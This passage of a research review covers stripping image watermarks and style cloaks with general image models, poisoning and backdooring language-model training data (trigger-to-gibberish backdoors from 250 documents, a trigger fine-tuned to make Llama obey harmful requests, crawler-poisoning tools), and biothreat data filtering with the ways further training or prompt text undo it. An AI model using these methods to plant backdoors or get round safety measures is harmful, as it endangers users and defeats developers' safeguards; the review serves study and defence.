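The general-purpose models did better in every row, though only barely on PRC. When both methods also cropped the picture, UnMarker, a specialised watermark remover, did better on Tree-Ring. The watermark survived in 18% of pictures with UnMarker and 56% with GPT-4o, OpenAI's image model.

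The Mist result is less relevant to living artists than it looks. It rests on 19 pictures by Van Gogh, whose style the generator had already learned, and on an automatic measure of style, which Hönig and colleagues avoided as unreliable. A second test of Mist used human judges but asked about pictures of cats. In more than 80% of pairs, the judges said that images made after GPT-4o had cleaned the training pictures looked more like proper cats than images made from unprotected pictures. GPT-4o had evidently improved the pictures as well as restoring them, which would be a drawback for a forger who needs to copy an artist's particular style.

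The cat test also found no significant difference between images from unprotected pictures and images from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. The test therefore did not establish that Mist was working, although with only about 20 pairs for each method, it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Do larger models remove more?

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger, more advanced models are better at removing protections. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest and smallest of the five models, was usually the weakest. It left 88% of PRC watermarks detectable, compared with 26% for FLUX, which has about 13 times as many weights. When GPT-4o then worked on a sample of the pictures where FLUX had failed, the estimated share still detectable fell to 6%.

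Size alone does not explain the ranking, however. SD3, with 2 billion weights, did slightly better than FLUX, with 12 billion, on UnGANable. SDXL, with 6.6 billion, removed all the PRC watermarks, though it changed the pictures more than FLUX did. The models also differ in age, training data and method, so the comparison is stronger evidence for "newer models remove more" than for any rule about size. Testing the effect of size would require models of several sizes trained in the same way on the same data.

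One experiment compared fine-tuning a model with switching to a better general model. When SDXL was fine-tuned on pairs of protected and unprotected faces, the share of faces still protected by UnGANable fell from 36% to 30%. With SD3, the share was 22% without fine-tuning.

Protectors can try to use the same models. Pleimling and colleagues put a restoring model inside the process that generates the perturbation, so that the optimisation would favour patterns that survive restoration. They tried this for UnGANable on 17 pictures, and only 17% kept their protection. For SIREN, the signal was still undetectable after restoration. In both cases the optimisation soon stopped making progress. These were two brief attempts with existing schemes, so they show that the obvious fix fails but don't rule out a resistant perturbation.

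### Hiding the signal in low frequencies

VINE resisted restoration far better than the other schemes, with 88% of its watermarks intact after FLUX. It puts its signal into low frequencies, which are the broad changes of brightness across a picture. The single-pixel calculation suggests why this helps, if s now stands for how unpredictable natural pictures are at a given frequency. Fine detail has little power in most photographs, so s is small and a restoring model removes nearly everything unusual. Broad changes vary a lot from one picture to the next, so s is larger. With s = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, k is 0.9, and most of the signal survives because the model cannot distinguish it from an ordinary difference in lighting.

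VINE's signal collects near the edges of the picture, where it is sometimes visible. Cropping 0.7% of the picture lowered detection from 100% to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues regard this as a flaw in its implementation and still consider low frequencies a promising direction.

Whether the idea would carry over from watermarks to artwork is uncertain. A watermark only has to be readable by a detector that its owner has built, whereas a style cloak has to mislead a generator that somebody else chooses. A broad change in colour or shading strong enough to do that may also be visible to the artist's audience.

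### Whether protection raises the cost of imitation

The Glaze team does not claim permanent protection. It compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues reply that a false sense of security can leave artists worse off, because they may publish work they would otherwise have withheld. Neither side has data on how artists respond to the tools. The LightShed team puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at 8.8 million.

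Removing the protection adds little work or expense for someone who imitates a single artist, because they have perhaps 20 pictures to restore and the software is free. Protection may still deter forgers who don't know that the pictures are protected or can't be bothered to restore them, but nobody has measured how many such forgers there are.

In a statement quoted by DailyAI, Nightshade's developers say they aim to make unlicensed training data more expensive, so that paying artists for a licence becomes a realistic alternative for companies. Restoring billions of pictures with a large diffusion model would be expensive. A detector such as LightShed reduces that cost, because a company can screen every picture with a smaller network and then restore or discard only those the network flags.

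If the company discards the poisoned pictures, the poison has failed, but the artist may be satisfied because the pictures stay out of the training data. Nightshade would then work as an opt-out request that the company has a practical reason to respect. It can't help with pictures that companies have already collected and used, as Shawn Shan, one of its developers, confirmed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023).

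## Junk and poisoned text in language model training

Some website owners now serve false pages to the programs that collect training data, much as Nightshade poisons images. They hope that enough bad text will make a model worse, and some AI developers fear it will. The evidence suggests that the amount of bad text often matters less than whether the rest of the training data contradicts it.

### Training on unfiltered web text

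Developers usually filter web text heavily before training a language model on it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this is necessary when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The samples ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

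Most of the experiments used the smallest sample and compared it with five filtered versions of itself:

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2 |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3 |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4 |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13 |
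| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1 |

The score was the average loss on three collections of cleaner text. The model with 15 million weights did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered ones, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones after enough training.

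The unfiltered sample may have done better because strict filters leave too little text. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still did better. This only partly resolves the concern, because the unfiltered sample was still almost seven times as large.

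With larger samples, the advantage of unfiltered text took longer to appear. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the unfiltered data to overtake one trained on RefinedWeb when the sample had 670 million tokens, but about ten passes when it had 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ calculations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Because that pool is also 24,000 times the size of the largest they tested, their results give developers no reason to stop filtering for now.

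The researchers also deliberately added two kinds of junk: random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and extra web documents with their words in random order. Both harmed the smallest model. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million weights did better with shuffled documents than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled documents as normal ones. With eight times as many, it had not caught up with the same model trained without them when training stopped, but it was still improving. The damage from random strings mostly shrank as models grew.

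A shuffled document still contains some information. If "France" and "Paris" keep appearing together, a model can learn that they are related. Random strings have no such content, but a large model can learn to recognise them and treat them separately. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns k tasks whose inputs do not overlap. If the model has room for only r independent patterns, its avoidable error is

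σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ

where the σ's measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. The error disappears once r reaches k, so a model with enough room can learn the junk without learning anything else less well.

Other experiments give a less comforting picture. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative damage was approximately

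Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

and both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage at large shares, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as the share shrinks. Suppose C doubles and a rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The larger model then suffers more when the share is above about 3%, and less when it is below. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the result does not simply mean that larger models are more fragile. Halder and colleagues also compared models after equal amounts of training, whereas Mohri and colleagues let each model train until it had got as much as possible from its data.

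All of these experiments concern text quality. A good virology paper would pass most quality filters, so the results do not show whether a filter for hazardous subjects works, or how its effect changes as models grow.

### 250 documents

A small amount of bad text can have a large effect if it teaches a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

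The training data grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size tested with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

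The pattern also held for a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text alone weakened the German backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. These are simple behaviours, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

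### Do larger models learn poison faster?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 pretrained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. All models saw the same data, so dilution could not explain differences between them.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend for the first two behaviours. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples in general, which fits the general benefit of pretraining. Another possibility is that safety training is easier to undo in larger models. The experiments do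 not distinguish between these explanations.

Newer pretraining studies differ on whether larger models retain more of the poison's effect after clean training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the share of poisoned data held fixed, planted behaviour tied to a trigger survived later clean training more strongly as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested opinions planted without a trigger, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over another. After pretraining, the shift in opinion was about equally strong in models of every size tested, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Clean instruction training then left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million weights.

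### Contested and uncontested data

A model can tolerate junk in its training data and still be vulnerable to 250 poisoned documents if the effect of the poison depends on how much other data contradicts it. Training data is contested if many other documents give a different answer in the same situation, and uncontested if almost none do. A false statement about the capital of France is contested, while a rare trigger followed by gibberish is uncontested because no ordinary document shows what should follow the trigger.

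Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model that can make this precise. It treats a prediction as a vote among training examples, weighted by their similarity s to the current input x:

P(y | x) = Σ s(x, xᵢ) over examples with answer y / Σ s(x, xᵢ) over all examples

Suppose the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues are trained on documents that average 1,000 tokens, and one document in 100,000 names the capital of France. Someone plants 250 documents that name Copenhagen as the capital, and another 250 that contain a trigger followed by gibberish. Let s be 1 for documents that match the prompt and 0 for all others.

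| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 12 million | 260 million |
| Documents that say Paris | 120 | 2,600 |
| Documents that say Copenhagen | 250 | 250 |
| Vote for Copenhagen | 68% | 9% |
| Documents with the trigger | 250 | 250 |
| Vote for gibberish after the trigger | 100% | 100% |

Adding training data dilutes a false claim about a country's capital, because the number of true statements about the capital grows with the corpus, but it doesn't dilute a backdoor trigger, because the added documents don't contain the trigger.

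The vote leaves out how a network learns. It implies that a single document with the trigger would be enough, but in practice 100 were too few. Ordinary documents are also slightly similar to a prompt that contains the trigger, so millions of them could together outweigh the poisoned ones. More clean text made very little difference, which suggests that networks separate text with the trigger from text without it very sharply.

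This explanation is an inference. None of these studies tested it directly by planting equal numbers of contested and uncontested documents in the training data of models of several sizes. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough documents naming Copenhagen would teach a model the wrong capital. They argue that such errors are rare in Common Crawl, and they had a language model check documents related to exam questions in four subjects. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was at least ten to one in all four subjects, although the check was very small relative to the archive.

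*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing part of the explanation. Krestnikov trained models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43% and 49% at every model size tested, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in the solutions' lengths.

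The true solutions contradicted the false ones equally often in both cases, so contradiction alone cannot explain the difference. Whether the falsehoods agree with one another also seems to matter. But the truth still prevailed over a single false rule of another kind, so consistency does not always preserve an error.

The results of Graf and colleagues loosely fit the distinction. In larger models, opinions about well-known companies, which are contested, faded more, while the triggers studied by Hu and colleagues persisted more. But the two studies used different models, data and later training.

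A pretrained model's earlier knowledge can also conflict with new documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained on documents about 40 false facts. Its acceptance rate for these facts rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. The test does not show whether prior knowledge limited the increase.

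### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean training data can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts with other names or no name.

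Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, without hidden signals in numbers. The classifier was trained on 500 digits with a white patch and the wrong label 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the share of other patched digits it classified as 7 from 10% to 61%.

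Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which one calls for German. Suppose the task is a feature of strength 1 and the trigger a feature of strength 0.2. The smallest weights that fit the poisoned data are

w = (1, 0.2) / 1.04

and the trigger alone then produces an output of only 0.04. Clean examples have the task without German, which forces the first weight to 0. To fit the poisoned examples, the second must rise to 5, and the trigger alone now produces an output of 1. In the terms used above, the clean data contests the link between the task and German but leaves the link between Michael and German uncontested.

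The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to happen. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect without removing it, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The experiments used fine-tuning and small models, so they do not show that ordinary web text would strengthen a backdoor during pretraining.

### False text served to crawlers

Website owners who poison text mostly use ready-made tools. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, traps crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain, from December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors and produces a new version for every request. Miasma sends suspected crawlers Poison Fountain's output, along with links that lead back to more of it. The Discourse Poison Fountain plugin serves the same material from internet forums.

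Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how far such text gets. They checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them. They then passed the output of the tools through public versions of the filters that developers use:

| Material | Documents that pass (%) |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code, StarCoder2 filter | 93.6 |
| Ordinary code from GitHub, StarCoder2 filter | 95.0 |
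| Poison Fountain text, C4 filter | 50.8 |
| Poison Fountain text, FineWeb filter | 13.0 |
| Poison Fountain text, DCLM filter | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes text, all three text filters | 2.0–6.7 |

The filters check the form of a text but not whether it is true. A rule about words without letters removed most of the Poison Fountain text that failed, and it removes real technical documentation even more often. The code result applies only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, since StarCoder2 does not take its data from web pages.

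Little of this material is known to have reached training data. Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents and 495 Nepenthes pages in the first half of 2026, all from sites run by the tools' own developers. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they collect, so the true numbers may be higher. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the tools' output, and the harm to any commercial model has not been measured.

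The experiments on junk suggest that the harm would be small. Nepenthes produces text that imitates the word patterns of real writing but makes no sense, much like the shuffled documents that did little harm to larger models. Poison Fountain's errors are more convincing, but they vary from document to document, and correct documentation contradicts many of them. Fewer documents would contradict false claims about an obscure subject. Those claims would mislead people who ask the model about that subject, but they wouldn't make the model much weaker overall.

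A backdoor would not help a site owner much either, because it leaves the model's other abilities almost intact, including whatever the model learned from the owner's pages.

The tools may still protect a site in simpler ways. If a crawler receives false text instead of an article, the article stays out of that copy of the data, although blocking the crawler would do the same. Mazes also waste a crawler's time. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In a maze made by a similar tool, Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests.

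### Trainers who rely on dilution

Scale protects a model reasonably well against scattered junk, but poorly against a consistent signal that nothing else in the training data contradicts. A larger corpus also gives an attacker more places to put such a signal. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that text added to a web page through public comments reaches training data. They multiply the share of pages with comments (3.4%) by the chance that the text survives extraction (71.9%) and then filtering (5.5%), which gives about 0.13%. This is low for any one page, but a simple backdoor also requires few poisoned documents.

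Stricter quality filters might not help. Zhang and colleagues ran data from three published poisoning attacks through filters, and the poisoned data passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean versions. Records of each document's source may be more useful because they do not depend on how the text looks.

Testing suspicious data separately can also mislead. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples looked harmless until mixed with clean ones. Checking the finished model with factual questions can miss the effects of poisoning too. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that false documents could push a model's decisions towards the false answer even when the model answered the direct question correctly.

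By the same reasoning, if a subject filter misses a few hazardous documents and nothing else in the corpus contradicts them, a larger corpus may not dilute their effect. But the figure of 250 documents does not apply here, because a laboratory procedure is much harder to learn than a switch to gibberish.

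## A language model trained without biothreat texts

A subject filter removes information from the training data, whereas image protections only disguise it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford provide the main evidence that removal can last. They trained several language models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information.

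### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages, and a developer can use the first one alone. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms. To make the list, the researchers had a large language model pick out specialised terms from about 15,000 biology papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. They then dropped terms that occur mostly in other biology papers.

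This rule flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, it found 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The list includes harmless terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so it can easily exclude an article about public health.

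The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each flagged document is to be threat-related. The researchers had it reject anything with an estimated probability above about 1%, so a document passes only if it looks clearly harmless, as an article advising people to cover their coughs might. Even so, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from the last phase of training from 9.36% to 4.96%.

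The simpler version, the "strong filter", rejects every flagged document throughout training. The "weak filter" does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then adds the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain more scientific papers and questions with answers. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to reach that total, so a shorter training run cannot explain the results.

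Filtering with both stages throughout takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.83% of the 3.1 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of that goes into generating training examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. The strong filter doesn't need the classifier. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because training computation grows with both the amount of text and the number of weights, while filtering computation depends only on the text.

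### Questions that a model can guess

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 questions with four possible answers each, including one about what a certain enzyme does when flu viruses copy themselves. The benchmark is a proxy because it tests harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. A high score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, which would also take practical laboratory skills and planning.

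The benchmark also has a serious flaw. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, where random guessing gives 25%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the possible answers and not the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two subsets that are harder to guess:

- One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which leaves 868.
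- The other has 1,076 questions, and the model never sees the four answers together. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer on its own, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a broad exam in 57 subjects.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
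| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Answers scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

On the 868 questions, both filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. When the researchers scored the answers separately, the strong filter left no advantage, and the weak filter left less than two points. Some of the 868 questions are probably still guessable, because the researchers discarded only those that all three models got right. The filters had little effect on general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak one lowered it by almost nothing.

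Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the lower scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

A more important limitation is that the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject. It scored 52.8% on the full benchmark, only seven points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% with separately scored answers. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning the basics, but not how much a filter would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise learn the subject well.

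The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because its keywords came from a collection of papers that includes the ones the benchmark's questions were based on. A developer trying to filter out real hazards may not have such a good description of what to remove.

### Teaching the subject back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models on the labelled biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This is only about 0.06% of the original training, but the papers were close to ideal for the test, for the same reason the keywords were.

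The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal features when it processes text on the unwanted subject and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise. Before any further training, it worked about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking led to lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering led to lower scores when the researchers scored each answer separately.

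Once training resumed, the model with circuit breaking soon scored as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining. According to their review of earlier work, a few hundred training steps or fewer had consistently undone such safeguards.

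The contrast was even clearer when the researchers trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model so much specialised biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but it probably wouldn't undo the effect of filtering.

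In their summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline after tampering, and they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. One of them, Stephen Casper, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The rising scores do not support that, since the models learned some of the missing material from papers.

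### Why removal lasts longer than disguise

Anyone who trains on a disguised picture already has its content in the file, but restoring knowledge that a filter removed requires finding documents on the missing subject and giving them to the model.

Unlearning, unlike filtering, removes knowledge that a model already has. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that the ideal result is the model a developer would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted data. Filtering produces that model directly, while unlearning is meant to approximate it with less computation. Even the ideal model can get some of the removed items right by generalising from the remaining data, which may be one reason the filtered models scored above chance on the multiple-choice questions.

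An unlearned model can perform like a model trained without the unwanted data on ordinary tests and still differ from it internally. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared several unlearning methods for image classifiers with retraining from scratch. The method that came closest to the retrained model's accuracy had the least similar internal features on the unwanted pictures. After partial relearning, its accuracy was also among the furthest from the retrained model's. A low score after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than the same score after filtering.

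Developers can filter only what they know to be a problem before training starts, so they will still need unlearning. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, makes this point but also argues that removing unwanted concepts after training can damage useful knowledge entangled with them. The alternative is to retrain with a better filter. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in total, even though the models were small by current standards.

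Filtering also depends on finding the documents that should be removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that tolerates more labelling mistakes. It directs what the model learns from documents labelled as unwanted into a designated set of weights, which the developer can later remove. Unlabelled documents on the same subject then tend to change mostly those weights too. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed the unwanted knowledge better than filtering did.

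Filtering seems to work less well against unwanted behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from another research group, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted further training on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and a few examples in the prompt more easily made it misbehave. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without learning any rare facts. Both models were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

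### How much training it takes to restore the knowledge

Even 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can train a model for 100 steps can usually continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. Making the full set of WMDP questions and training papers cost more than $200,000, and documents about real hazards may be harder to collect and check. But the researchers say the link between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

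A later experiment suggests that filtering alone may offer much less protection than 305 million tokens implies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed to train on before it could predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. An unlearning step after training raised this only to 150,000.

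The two results are hard to compare because they measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts needed to answer questions. Medicine is also broad and overlaps with the biology left in the data. Still, the comparison shows that how strong a filter looks depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

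Glarou and Jaggi also tried to actively suppress the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the suppression did little damage to its general abilities. A medical library holds far more text than that, but the result suggests that developers can use the removed documents to make the subject harder for a model to recover.

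A more fundamental challenge comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a lack of information does not guarantee slow learning, and give a simple example. Let x be a feature that the model already computes, equal to +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be y = x. The model's output is a·x, with a = 0 because it has never trained on this task. The output therefore contains no information about the answer. The loss is

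½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. A single training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model now answers perfectly.

In Tripuraneni and Jordan's terms, the filter has removed f, the function that turns features into answers, but the representation h was already good enough for the model to learn f at once. A long laboratory procedure is very different, because no existing feature is likely to contain all its details. The example shows why a developer cannot infer how long a filter will keep working just from knowing that the data is missing.

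Rosati and colleagues also tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. Models with different weights can produce identical outputs but learn at different speeds. When they changed the strong-filter model's weights without changing its outputs, it learned a set of benchmark questions about as fast as the original unfiltered model. They also changed the unfiltered model's weights in a way that kept its outputs the same but made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that the filtered model's original resistance to learning came from how the weights represented the model rather than from missing information.

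That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The runs lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original tests. On questions held out from training, the filtered model scored 54% after the change, while the unfiltered model scored 60% without it. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect of the missing data. A fairer test would also look for the change that makes the unfiltered model learn fastest. The results do show that how fast a model learns in short tests is a poor measure of what knowledge it lacks.

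Other kinds of models may behave differently. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the performance lost to filtering.

### Text supplied with the question

A user can give a filtered model missing information in the prompt, without changing the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of threat-related biology papers. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but with it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

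Suppose, for example, that a prompt contains a note about an invented beetle that lays 40 eggs every June, and the question is how many eggs it lays in five years. No model has learned anything about this beetle, but a reasonably good one can answer 200 by finding the relevant number in the note and multiplying it by five. Models learn to do this from texts on every subject, including recipes, court rulings and football reports.

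Filtering a subject out of the training data lowers P(answer | question), the probability of the right answer given only the question. It has much less effect on P(answer | question, passage), because the passage supplies the fact and the model learns to read from the remaining data. A developer could weaken that reading ability only by removing so much text that the model would become bad at almost everything else. Even a filter that caught every relevant document would not solve the problem, because it would leave reading comprehension intact.

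However, the test was easy. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. A lack of background knowledge could matter more in a real project, which might require someone to combine many papers, notice mistakes and fill in omitted steps. Even with the abstract, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because the best answers draw on both the text and the model's own knowledge.

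### Combined safeguards and search tools

Circuit breaking can help when the prompt supplies relevant text because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models became much worse at answering the questions with an abstract in the prompt. The combination also protected better than filtering alone when the prompt contained example questions and answers. Adding false documents to the training data had no clear benefit over filtering alone.

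But no tested combination withstood both further training and supplied text. Further training can remove circuit breaking, and the filter then offers little protection because the missing facts are in the prompt. For an open-weight model, the two safeguards together can work better than either one alone against a user who only trains the model or only supplies text, but a determined user can do both.

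Search tools make supplied text a practical concern because a model with web search can find missing information itself. *SafeSearch* (2025) found a strong correlation in search agents between unsafe search queries and harmful answers (r = 0.75), although it was weaker when the prompts were designed to get around the agents' safeguards. These agents had not trained on filtered data, and the correlation does not prove that the searches caused the harmful answers. But it suggests that safety tests without search can miss some of the risk.

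O'Brien and colleagues reply that people could search directly for information that is easy to find online, so the model probably adds little. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that repeats a web page than for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, compare them and help plan the work. Such an agent mainly contributes its general ability to reason and carry out tasks, which the filter is meant to preserve. Filtering is likely to help most when the missing information is hard to find, because neither the user nor the search tool can then easily supply it.

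A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without the hazardous material and give it access to a separate database only when it works for vetted researchers, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. A vaccine laboratory could then use the information without the company giving every other customer access to it. The company would also have to control web search and the documents that users upload. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users run the model on their own computers and decide what it reads.

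## Replacing hazardous facts with false ones

Filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge, and falsification is meant to fill that gap with false facts before an attacker can supply the true ones. A developer can also try falsification on a model that already knows the subject, when it is too late to filter its training data.

### How synthetic document training works

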